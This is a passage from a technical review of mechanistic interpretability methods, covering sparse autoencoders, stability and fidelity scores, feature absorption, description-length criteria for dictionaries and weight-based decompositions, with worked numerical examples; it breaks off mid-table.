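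The researchers therefore switched to tasks that people could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They asked participants to click where a component would respond in a new image, or to describe the component in words. Confidence was still a poor guide to accuracy. Of the six models, participants felt most confident with DINOv2 but scored lowest with it on the clicking task.

Another objection is that a component can match a concept the network doesn't use. Network Dissection compares a unit's activations with labels and ignores what later layers do with the unit. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same problem with linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a concept from a layer's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that one method explained the class "bathroom" using concepts such as toilets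 and showers, which are harder to learn than the class itself. This makes it doubtful that the network detects these objects first and uses them to identify the bathroom.

An interpretability score can be high even for structure that the network never learned. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored directions by the similarity of the images that most activated them. Directions found by clustering a trained network's activations scored higher than its neurons, but a similar gap appeared in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage must come from the images or the architecture.

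One reply is to require evidence that a component matters to the network. In their 2024 experiments, Colin and colleagues measured importance by multiplying a component's activation by the sensitivity of the network's output to it. This measure can exclude idle components, but it can't replace the interpretability test, because a change of basis redistributes importance among components without changing the total. In the two-neuron example with activations (2, 0), only one neuron contributes to the next unit. After the rotation, both components contribute, so both look important.

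A score for each component also doesn't measure how many components a person can handle. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked participants to identify the relevant concepts in images. They recognised 72% of the concepts when an explanation used eight and 57% when it used 32, and most preferred explanations with no more than 32. AlexNet's fifth layer alone has 256 units. A practical criterion would therefore have to limit the number of components in an explanation and require each one to be clear.

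It is also hard to train a decomposition to be interpretable. Training works by small adjustments, but the number of detectors changes only when a unit crosses the IoU threshold. Human judgments are slow and expensive, and Klindt and colleagues put the cost of one large experiment at $12,000. They built an automatic substitute that uses a measure of visual similarity instead of participants. It agreed reasonably well with people only in early layers, where it scored 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A decomposition trained to score well on such a substitute might also learn to exploit its errors.

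*Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) searches for a rotation of a classifier's activations after which each position in an image activates very few components, ideally just one. The search uses no human judgments or concept labels. Every rotation is perfectly faithful, and the search optimises sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability.

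## Sparsity as the added constraint: dictionaries for language-model activations

Sparsity is easier to optimise than human interpretability because a computer can measure it on every input during training. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require sparsity as well as faithfulness. Sparsity rules out the identity decomposition whenever another dictionary can rebuild the activations from fewer components. Under some conditions it leaves only one possible decomposition, though that decomposition can still be wrong.

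### The penalty and why it rejects the identity

For an activation x with reconstruction x̂ and strengths f, Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of strength, and λ sets the price. A penalty on the number of active entries would be more direct but, like the number of concept detectors, that number changes in jumps. Every direction must also have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could make its directions longer and its strengths smaller until the penalty almost vanished, with x̂ unchanged.

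The two-neuron example shows how the penalty works. Suppose a layer's activations are always (2, 0) or (1, 1). Three dictionaries reconstruct both without error, but their penalties differ (with λ = 1):

| Directions in the dictionary | Penalty on (2, 0) | Penalty on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| The rotation: (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| One direction per input: (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 2 | 1.41 |

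The neurons beat the rotation only if more than about 41% of the inputs are (2, 0). The third dictionary is at least as good as both on every input, because it needs only one entry at a time. Its encoder can compute the two strengths as ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and √2 ReLU(h₂). Like the other two, it is an invertible change of basis, so faithfulness could never have picked it out. (Taken to its limit, the same preference favours a dictionary with one entry for every data point, which is a trivial solution of its own.)

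The penalty also makes the reconstruction less faithful. If an entry's true strength is a, the value of f that minimises (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2, so the SAE always underestimates the strength. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. It can't copy an activation with more than K nonzero coordinates, so this limit excludes the identity directly. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry, sets strengths below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

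### When a sparse representation is unique

If a dictionary has more entries than dimensions, many combinations of its directions add up to the same activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that working out the strength of each direction from the activation looks impossible, since there are more unknowns than equations. It is possible only because most of the strengths are zero.

How sparse they must be depends on how much the directions overlap. Let μ be the largest overlap in the dictionary, meaning the largest absolute dot product between two different directions of length 1. If an activation has a representation with at most K active entries, and

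μ < 1/(2K − 1),

then no other representation of it is that sparse. With μ = 0.1, the condition is 2K − 1 < 10, which allows K up to 5.

To prove this, suppose two different lists of strengths, each with at most K nonzero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference g would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and the directions weighted by g would add up to zero. Let gⱼ be the entry of g with the largest absolute value. The dot product of the weighted sum with direction j is gⱼ plus at most 2K − 1 other terms, each at most μ|gⱼ| in absolute value. Because the sum is zero, these terms must cancel gⱼ, which they can't do if (2K − 1)μ is less than 1.

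This result assumes a known dictionary, but an SAE has to find the dictionary too. Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved that the data can determine it. Suppose that two different K-sparse lists of strengths never produce the same activation, and that the data include enough different combinations of the dictionary's entries. Then any other dictionary of the same size that represents all the data as sparsely must match the original, except in the order and scale of its entries. Sparsity can therefore exclude every re-mixing but one, which faithfulness can't do. However, the theorem assumes that the data are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

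The overlap condition is also very strict for dictionaries of realistic size. If we drew 221,000 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap would be about 0.14, and the condition would allow K to be at most 4. SAEs often use dozens of entries at a time, so the condition does not guarantee that their representations are unique. They may still be unique in most cases, because few pairs overlap that much.

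### Scoring dictionaries on fidelity and stability

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) turn the condition into a score called stability, which they pair with R² as a measure of fidelity. Let K_q be the q-quantile of the number of active entries per input, and μ_q the q-quantile of the overlap between pairs of directions. Stability is the largest q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1). It doesn't measure whether a second training run would find the same directions.

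They also propose a new design, the BiJumpReLU SAE, which has a positive and a negative threshold and sets any strength between them to zero. Each direction can then have a positive or negative strength. A theorem motivates the thresholds by showing that if the directions overlap little enough and the active strengths are similar enough in size, a threshold can separate the active entries from interference, which an ordinary ReLU would let through. The strengths of the active entries still contain interference from one another, so the reconstruction isn't exact in general.

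For their main comparison, Hu and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the outputs of MLP layers, taken after a normalisation step and before the model adds them to the residual stream. In Gemma2-2B each output is a vector of 2,304 numbers, and they collected 300,000 of these vectors from Wikipedia text at each of six layers. The table gives their results in per cent, averaged over the six layers, along with those for Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models.

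| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 entries | 72.17 | 67.87 |
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 entries | 75.52 | 67.43 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 75.46 | 85.58 |
| TopK, K = 20 | 79.61 | 84.86 |
| TopK, K = 50 | 88.68 | 39.34 |
| AbsTopK (50 largest, either sign) | 88.11 | 39.07 |
| JumpReLU | 94.91 | 98.41 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.25 | 99.78 |

BiJumpReLU had the best averages on both measures here and in the seven other combinations of model and dataset, which included two image generators.

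For TopK SAEs, the stability column mostly measures K, so it is less informative about the directions than it seems. With K = 50, a pair passes only if its overlap is below 1/99, or about 0.01. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02, and about 37% of random pairs would pass, so the TopK score of 39.34 is close to what a random dictionary would get. With K = 20, the limit rises to 1/39, about 78% of random pairs would pass, and the measured score rises to 84.86.

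BiJumpReLU's high fidelity should also be treated with caution. Its dictionary for Gemma2-2B had about 221,000 entries, not far short of the 300,000 activations from each layer. By comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained their much smaller dictionary on 8 billion activations. Hu, Cao and colleagues had earlier found, in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), that reconstruction was highly faithful only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. They infer that more data contain more atoms, their name for the basic components. Alternatively, a large dictionary may reconstruct well because it can store individual activations. Scores on new text would help to separate the two explanations, since memorised activations would be of little use there.

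Hu and colleagues also tested whether stable dictionaries have clearer entries. They sampled ten entries from each SAE and up to ten inputs that activated each entry. A language model, with human checks, then found the largest group of those inputs that shared a meaning. For image generators, a person did this instead. An entry's score was the size of that group divided by the number of inputs sampled. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, these scores rose with stability (a rank correlation of 0.71). But an entry that responds to only one input gets a perfect score, so memorisation could raise this measure too.

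Clear components need not match human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared their components with 2,135 categories from HowNet, a database in which experts have labelled words with basic units of meaning. A single component recovered only about 1% of the categories. In Gemma2-2B, the best single component for a category had an average F1 score of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. Combining an average of 62 components per category raised the average score to 0.81.

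### Which neurons scored badly

In their 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues report that, on the same two measures, neurons averaged an R² of 1 but a stability of only 0.5% across three language models. Published SAEs averaged an R² of 48.8% and a stability of 68.2%. The 2026 paper finds the same pattern and describes neurons as the native coordinates of the activations.

The low score is puzzling given that description. Coordinate axes are perpendicular, so under the ordinary dot product their largest overlap, μ, is zero. The condition μ < 1/(2K − 1) then holds for every K, so the axes should have perfect stability.

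According to the methods section of the 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues scored the hidden neurons of the MLPs rather than coordinate axes, which resolves the puzzle. They gave the models the names of about 20,000 people, places and other entities and recorded each neuron's activation at the last token. As the neuron's direction they took the matching column of the MLP's second matrix, which is what the neuron adds to the MLP's output when it fires. The output is exactly the sum of these columns weighted by the activations, which explains the perfect fidelity. But Gemma2-2B has 9,216 neurons in each layer and only 2,304 output dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

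Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an inner product they estimate from data, but the neurons would probably have scored badly under the ordinary dot product too. These models use smooth nonlinearities that rarely output exactly zero, so nearly all 9,216 neurons count as active on every input. To pass, a pair's overlap would have to be below 1/18,431, or about 0.00005. If the directions were random, only about 0.2% of pairs would pass under the ordinary dot product, which is not far from the reported 0.5%. The low score therefore mainly reflects the large number of active neurons. Excluding very weak activations from the count would give a smaller K and a higher score.

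### How much depends on the inner product

The choice of inner product matters much more for true coordinate axes, such as those of the residual stream. Hu and colleagues reject the ordinary dot product because an invertible change of basis alters the angles between directions without affecting the network's behaviour. They therefore define the overlap of two directions as dᵢᵀSdⱼ, where S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹ and the columns of D are the dictionary's directions.

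This definition rates dictionaries with exactly as many entries as dimensions too highly. For any invertible matrix D, DᵀSD = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹D = I, so all its directions count as perpendicular. Both the residual-stream coordinates and a random re-mixing of them would have perfect fidelity and stability.

In practice, the researchers estimate S as the inverse of the average of kkᵀ, where k is an activation from Wikipedia text, so the result depends on correlations in the data. Suppose two coordinates each have an average square of 1, and their product averages 0.5. When rescaled to length 1 under the estimated inner product, the two axes overlap by 0.5. If both coordinates are usually active, K = 2 and the overlap must be below 1/3, so the axes fail this condition. The rotated directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't overlap, so they satisfy it.

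The same holds in any number of dimensions. For any S estimated this way, an n-dimensional space has infinitely many sets of n perpendicular directions, and each set reconstructs the activations exactly. Trivial solutions can therefore satisfy both fidelity and stability. Only an explicit requirement that few entries be active, such as the penalty in the SAE's loss, excludes them.

The researchers offer weak evidence for their inner product when they show that it corrects the angles between activations. Under the dot product, the activations of 128 randomly chosen entities point in similar directions even when the entities are unrelated, whereas the angles centre on 90 degrees under the new product. But dividing by the average of kkᵀ would push the angles between independent activations towards 90 degrees in almost any large dataset.

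### Sparse dictionaries with the wrong features

Sparsity can also favour a wrong dictionary over the right one. Suppose a model represents "this word begins with S" by the direction (1, 0) and "this word is *short*" by (0, 1). The second feature never occurs without the first, so the word "short" gives the activation (1, 1), while other words beginning with S give, for example, (2, 0). These are the two inputs from the earlier table, where the penalty was lower for the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. An SAE with that dictionary has an entry that seems to detect words beginning with S but does not activate on "short", because the entry for "short" already includes the "begins with S" direction.

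Chanin and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, and found entries with such gaps in SAEs trained on language models. Absorption is especially troublesome for monitoring a model, since an entry can look reliable on most examples but miss particular ones. The theorem on recovering the dictionary does not apply here, because the data never contain the second feature alone and so lack the variety of combinations that the theorem requires.

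A poor choice of K causes a related problem. Suppose that two perpendicular features, a and b, each have length 1, and that the inputs a, b and a + b are equally common. The correct dictionary reconstructs all three inputs exactly if the SAE may use two entries at a time, but leaves a squared error of 1 on a + b if it may use only one. In the second case, tilting the entry for a about 32 degrees towards b adds a small error on a but reduces the error on a + b by more, so the total over the three inputs falls from 1 to 0.38. Training would reward the SAE for mixing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report this kind of mixing in *Sparse but Wrong*, and argue that SAEs need the correct L0 to learn the correct features. But nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. If K is too large, the sparsity constraint rules out fewer decompositions, and once K reaches the number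 of dimensions, the identity is allowed again.

Making the network itself sparse doesn't guarantee that each neuron represents one feature either. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that fires for two features. SAEs minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy, so they may avoid this problem.

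### Sparse features that the network does not use

An SAE learns only from activations, so its entries could describe the text without playing a part in the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues checked several entries for this. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the entry. When they removed its contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. A dictionary for a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, contained an entry whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first. An arbitrary re-mixing of the neurons would be unlikely to pass either test. However, Bricken and colleagues chose these entries partly because they were easy to analyse.

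In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found SAE entries that tracked a property of the text but didn't appear to control it. They trained small transformers on artificial languages with known grammars, including a simplified English, and then trained SAEs on the output of the first of two blocks. One entry was active only on adjectives. When the researchers forced it to ten different values while the model wrote sentences, neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. In a language of arithmetic expressions, another entry was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence, but forcing it up or down didn't change how many expressions the model wrote.

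Results also varied greatly with the training set-up. For the arithmetic language, Menon and colleagues measured how often the model still produced valid sequences when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. TopK SAEs averaged 99.88% without normalisation and 0% with both the inputs and the reconstructions normalised. The models are tiny, so neither result shows how common these failures are in large ones.

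The most direct test of whether SAE features reflect learned computation is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with K = 32 on the original models and on several versions with random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix at random but kept its original mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so repeated tokens had different embeddings.

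A language model then explained each of 100 entries per SAE. To score an explanation, the researchers asked the model to use it to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

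Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparsity may already be present in the text. Most words and topics are rare, and a random network may preserve or even strengthen this structure without computing anything useful. An SAE can then find sparse, easily described components that don't result from the network's training, much as clustering did in untrained image classifiers.

The components did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In random networks, an entry usually responded to one token or a few at every depth, while in trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers routinely compare their SAEs with ones trained on randomised networks, and measure how abstract the features are as well as how easily a model can describe them.

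## Description length as the added constraint: sending GPT-2's activations as a message

Sparsity depends on how many components are active, not on the size of the dictionary. An SAE can therefore keep lowering its L0 by adding more specialised entries, until it has one for every activation. Description length, the number of bits needed to state something under a fixed code, increases with both the number of active components and the size of the dictionary. Raw activations make a long message because the sender must include every coordinate. A huge dictionary also makes a long message, because it takes many bits to say which entry is active and many more to transmit the dictionary itself.

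### The shortest message

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation of a set of data is the shortest description of that data (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978 to choose between statistical models. It relies on the fact that any regularity in data allows a shorter description. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001. A one-line program can print this string, but a string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

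The simplest version of MDL splits the message into two parts and minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data with the hypothesis's help. Suppose we want to fit a curve to n points. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all of them, so we would always choose it if we looked only at the error, much as faithfulness alone always accepts the identity decomposition. But its coefficients take many bits to state. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large errors, which take many bits to list. The total is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

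Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. A sender wants to transmit a network's activations to a receiver, who will accept errors up to a set limit, measured either as reconstruction error or as the rise in the model's loss. For each activation, the sender transmits a code listing the active dictionary entries and their strengths. The sender also transmits the decoder once, so that the receiver can turn the codes back into activations. The description length is the total number of bits in the codes and the decoder. The best SAE is the one with the smallest description length among those that meet the error limit.

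### Three ways to send GPT-2's activations

The sender needs B bits for the strength of each active entry and log₂ D bits to say which of the D entries it is. A code with L0 active entries therefore takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues work this out for an SAE that Joseph Bloom released in *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*. The SAE describes the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. It has about 25,000 entries, and an average of 65 are active on each token. Strengths are always positive, so they drop the sign bit from an 8-bit number and allow 7 bits for each strength. Each label takes another 14.6 bits, which makes 21.6 bits per active entry and about 1,405 bits per token.

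The alternative is to send the residual-stream coordinates as they are. There are 768 of them, always in the same order, so they need no labels and take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. Because they can be negative, adding a sign bit to each would bring the total to 6,144 bits. The SAE's message is about a quarter as long, but it explains only 93% of the variance, whereas the raw activations are exact.

The third option takes sparsity to its limit, with one dictionary entry for every possible input. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries, only one of which is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits per token. But identifying the active entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, and their bound adds 7 bits for its strength, which makes 2,006. The published figure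 multiplies 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. When a reader asked about this in the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, an author confirmed the multiplication and said the smaller value still exceeds 1,405.

That is true, but with the correction, the dictionary that memorises every input beats the raw activations instead of coming last. Its disadvantage against the SAE also depends on a wasteful code, since a label of 1,999 bits treats all strings of 128 tokens as equally likely, although most are gibberish. GPT-2's loss on ordinary text is about 3.3 nats, or 4.8 bits, per token, so a code based on its predictions could identify a text of 128 tokens in about 610 bits. The SAE's codes would also shrink if common entries had shorter labels, so these figures don't settle which of the two would give the shorter message.

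Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary rules out memorisation. Nobody could transmit 50,257¹²⁸ entries, but a sender could transmit one for each activation in a real dataset, such as the 300 million tokens on which Bloom trained the SAE. With that many entries, a label takes only 28 bits and the whole code 35, one-fortieth of the SAE's 1,405. But the dictionary then contains every activation in full, which adds 5,376 bits per token. The SAE's dictionary adds less than half a bit per token, because the sender transmits its 19 million numbers only once for all 300 million tokens.

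| What the sender uses | Codes, bits per token | Dictionary, bits per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with about 25,000 entries | 1,405 | 0.4 | 1,405 |
| Raw residual-stream coordinates | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One entry per activation in the data | 35 | 5,376 | 5,411 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations because it adds a negligible number of bits per activation when the dataset is large. This is reasonable only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data.

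Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) had already proposed counting the information in both the codes and the dictionary, and defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. In tests on synthetic data with a known number of features, dictionaries of the correct size gave the best trade-off between total information and error. On the one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, however, total information did not generally correspond to how interpretable or sparse the components were. Some dictionaries with hundreds of active entries had lower totals than much sparser ones.

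### Why the entries must be readable one at a time

A powerful nonlinear decoder could make the message shorter still, but the codes might then be impossible to read. To see why, take two concepts, A and B, that are each either present or absent. If an entry is active with probability p, the best code for it takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An entry for either one takes H(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the two together take 0.938. If A and B occur together on 9% of inputs, they differ on only 2%, so the sender could replace the entry for B with one that means "B differs from A". The new entry takes H(0.02) = 0.141 bits, which reduces the total to 0.610. But it adds B to the reconstruction when A is absent and removes B when A is present, so nobody can interpret it without checking A.

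Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a code z, then e(z₁ + z₂ + …) must approximately equal e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …, where each zᵢ contains a single entry. Understanding the entries separately must be enough to understand them together, because a dictionary of 25,000 entries has more than 300 million pairs, too many to study for interactions. The requirement also lets researchers predict what will happen if they switch one entry on or off.

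Every linear decoder satisfies independent additivity, because it adds up one fixed vector for each active entry. The raw activations and all their reversible re-mixings have linear decoders, so they satisfy it too. Independent additivity therefore can't replace the preference for short messages. It restricts which decoders are allowed, and we then use description length to choose among them.

### When a combination deserves its own entry

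Larger SAEs tend to divide the entries of smaller ones into finer categories, which is known as feature splitting. This can be useful, as when an entry for mathematical terminology divides into entries for quantifiers and for category theory. But Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts, which take up space in the dictionary without explaining much more.

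Ayonrinde and colleagues show how sparsity encourages such splitting. An SAE can represent concepts A and B with two entries and use both when the concepts occur together. It can also use three entries that are never active together, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for A and B together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second has a lower L0 if the concepts ever occur together, because it then needs one active entry instead of two.

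Giving a conjunction its own entry can lower L0 but lengthen the message. If A and B are independent and each present 10% of the time, both are present 1% of the time and each occurs alone 9% of the time. Adding an entry for the conjunction lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, but the message grows from 0.938 bits to 2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954. If the concepts occur together 9% of the time, each occurs alone only 1% of the time, and the length falls to 2H(0.01) + H(0.09), or about 0.60 bits. The break-even joint frequency is about 2.5%, so the conjunction gets its own entry under MDL only if the two concepts occur together considerably more often than chance.

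Description length can also help choose between explanations that have the same L0 and reconstruction error, as *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* proposes. For example, two entries that are each active on 10% of inputs have the same L0 as a pair active on 19% and 1%, but the first pair takes 0.938 bits to encode and the second takes 0.782.

Hierarchical concepts are harder to handle. Suppose that 10% of inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird. The natural entries are "animal" and "bird", which have an L0 of 0.15 and a description length of H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits. The entries "bird" and "any other animal" have an L0 of 0.10 and a description length of 0.573 bits. The second pair scores better on both criteria, but it has no single entry that responds to all animals, which is the same problem as feature absorption.

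Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building the hierarchy into the code. The sender first reports whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits, fewer than the second pair. MDL can therefore favour the natural concepts here, but only if the researchers design a code with the right hierarchy, and the difference is tiny.

### Handwritten digits

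To test MDL on real data, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The SAEs differed in width and sparsity but had the same mean squared error on test images, 0.0150. The researchers rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and calculated the codes' length from the entropy of each entry.

The narrow SAEs with many active entries needed long codes, mainly because they had many strengths to send. Their entries looked like small fragments of digits. The wide SAEs with few active entries also needed long codes, because it took more bits to specify which entries were active. Their entries looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest codes came from an SAE between these extremes, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

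This is the result the theory predicts, and strokes are a sensible way to divide up a digit. But the researchers judged the entries by looking at samples, and they tested only one small dataset. They also counted only the bits for the codes, not the dictionary. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so at 5 bits per pixel, every 1,000 dictionary entries would add about 65 bits per image. Including those bits would favour narrower SAEs. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* acknowledges that MDL can't always exclude dictionaries that memorise the data, because the outcome depends on the dataset and the error limit.

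### Does the choice of code decide the answer?

A standard objection to MDL is that a hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a long one in another, so the procedure is, as Grünwald puts it, "in danger of becoming arbitrary". This problem is limited for general-purpose programming languages, because the shortest programs that print the same data in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data are. But that constant can matter a great deal in small datasets, and no program can find the shortest description of every dataset. Grünwald's main reply to the objection is that later versions of MDL prescribe the code with the best worst-case performance for a given family of models. However, the simple form of this prescription covers only a finite number of fairly well-behaved families.

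The SAE calculations use simpler codes, whose details affect the numbers. The bound for GPT-2 includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the 65 active entries, although the order carries no information. A code that ignored the order would need about 1,100 bits instead of 1,405, a difference too small to affect the comparison with the raw activations.

A more fundamental choice is whether to code the entries separately or together. In the example with concepts A and B, suppose the sender has one label for each of the four possible cases (neither, A alone, B alone, both), with shorter labels for the more common cases. The dictionaries with two and three entries then give messages of the same length, because they describe the same four cases with the same probabilities. This holds for any re-mixing of the codes that the receiver can undo. If we always used the best code for the whole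 message, we could not use description length to tell the codes from their re-mixed copies, just as we cannot use faithfulness.

Independent additivity justifies coding entries separately. People will read the entries one at a time, so the code should count the bits for each entry separately. The preference for some bases over others therefore comes from an assumption about how people understand explanations, and MDL quantifies that assumption.

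### Short codes that mix concepts

Even with a linear decoder, the entries of a short code may not be readable. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello study this in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), using artificial data in which each activation is the sum of the concepts present. They measure a code's length by its number of active entries rather than in bits. An entry counts as pure if it points along a single concept, and as polysemantic if it points between several.

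If the concepts are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and under some further simplifying assumptions, the L0 (average number of active entries) of an SAE with only pure entries plus its average squared error equals the average number of concepts present. In the example where A and B usually occur together, that sum is 0.20. A pure SAE limited to one active entry at a time has an L0 of 0.11 and an error of 0.09, because it has to drop one concept whenever both are present. Adding an entry for the conjunction reduces the error to zero at the same L0. A pure SAE can reach zero error only by raising its L0 to 0.20.

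The conjunction also reduced the message's length in bits, so we would choose it under MDL too. Whether this is a failure depends on what we want from a component. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept an entry for a combination that is common enough, whereas Mencattini and colleagues count the same entry as polysemantic. If two concepts nearly always occur together, a combined entry summarises the data well but may hide the rare cases in which one occurs without the other.

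One response is to add purity as a third requirement, but researchers can't measure it directly in a language model because they don't know the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues worked out how a valid measure of polysemanticity would have to behave, then tested whether existing measures behave that way on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. No widely used measure clearly passed. A measure that relies on a language model's explanations of the entries did worse than much simpler ones.

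### Blocks of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues use description length to question whether a component should be a single direction. Their block-sparse featurizers group the dictionary's directions into blocks. When a block is active, the code can use all of its directions, with positive or negative strengths. An ordinary SAE is roughly the case where each block has one direction.

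They trained 288 of these featurizers on activations from DINOv3, an image model. The reconstructions improved with more blocks, more active blocks and more directions per block, so reconstruction quality always favoured the largest dictionary. They therefore compared the number of bits needed to send an activation at a fixed error:

bits for which blocks are active + bits for their strengths + bits for the remaining error + the dictionary's bits / N,

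where N is the number of activations that share the dictionary. Unlike the GPT-2 calculation, this includes the dictionary, and the third term puts every featurizer at the same error. For their main comparison, they set the error at 20% of the variance, because linear probes that classify images lost almost no accuracy at that level.

Blocks save bits because one label covers several directions. Choosing 8 of 4,096 blocks takes about 81 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE using the same number of directions would have to choose 32 of 16,384, which takes about 330 bits. But larger blocks require sending more strengths. In the design that keeps the directions within a block perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. In another design the best size was one to three, so a single direction sometimes did as well as a block. Fel and colleagues caution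 that the differences near the minimum were small and that they tested only a few sizes, so they trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size.

A separate measurement supports the same range. Blocks allowed 16 directions each effectively used only two to four on average. Blocks can also undo some feature splitting. In the image classifier Inception v1, neurons and SAE entries each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations, but a single block represented all orientations as one connected loop.

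The directions inside a block can still be re-mixed. Rotating them together with their strengths changes neither the reconstruction nor which blocks are active, so the individual directions have no special meaning. Fel and colleagues treat the whole block as the component and use PCA to choose axes for displaying what varies within it.

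## Splitting a network by its weights: toy models with known parts and classifiers divided by class

Dictionaries and blocks of directions describe a network's activations. Other methods split the weights used to compute those activations. For these methods, faithfulness usually means that the components add up to the original weights. Many useless decompositions also meet this condition, so the methods need further requirements.

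### Two trivial ways to split the weights

The simplest component of a weight matrix is a rank-1 matrix. Multiplying the incoming activations by it gives an output along one fixed direction, in proportion to how far the activations point in one input direction. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-1 matrices that add up to it.

One trivial decomposition treats the whole network as a single component. It is faithful, and every input needs only one component, but that component is as complicated as the network. At the other extreme, each weight can be its own component. This is also faithful, and the components are very simple, since a matrix with one nonzero entry has rank 1. But a layer's incoming activations are rarely exactly zero, so a typical input needs nearly all the components.

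Braun and colleagues therefore require minimality and simplicity as well as faithfulness in their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Minimality means that each input needs as few components as possible, which excludes the split into single weights. Simplicity means that each component has a low rank and spans few layers, which excludes the whole network. They derive minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle. With C components in total, describing the ones that an input needs takes

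log₂ C + α × rank

bits for each of them, where log₂ C bits identify the component, α is the number of bits allowed for each rank-1 piece, and the rank is summed over all the network's matrices.

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which represents five features in two dimensions, illustrates this. It first multiplies the input by a matrix W with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Suppose one feature is present and α is 7.

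| Components of W | Number of components | Needed for one feature | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
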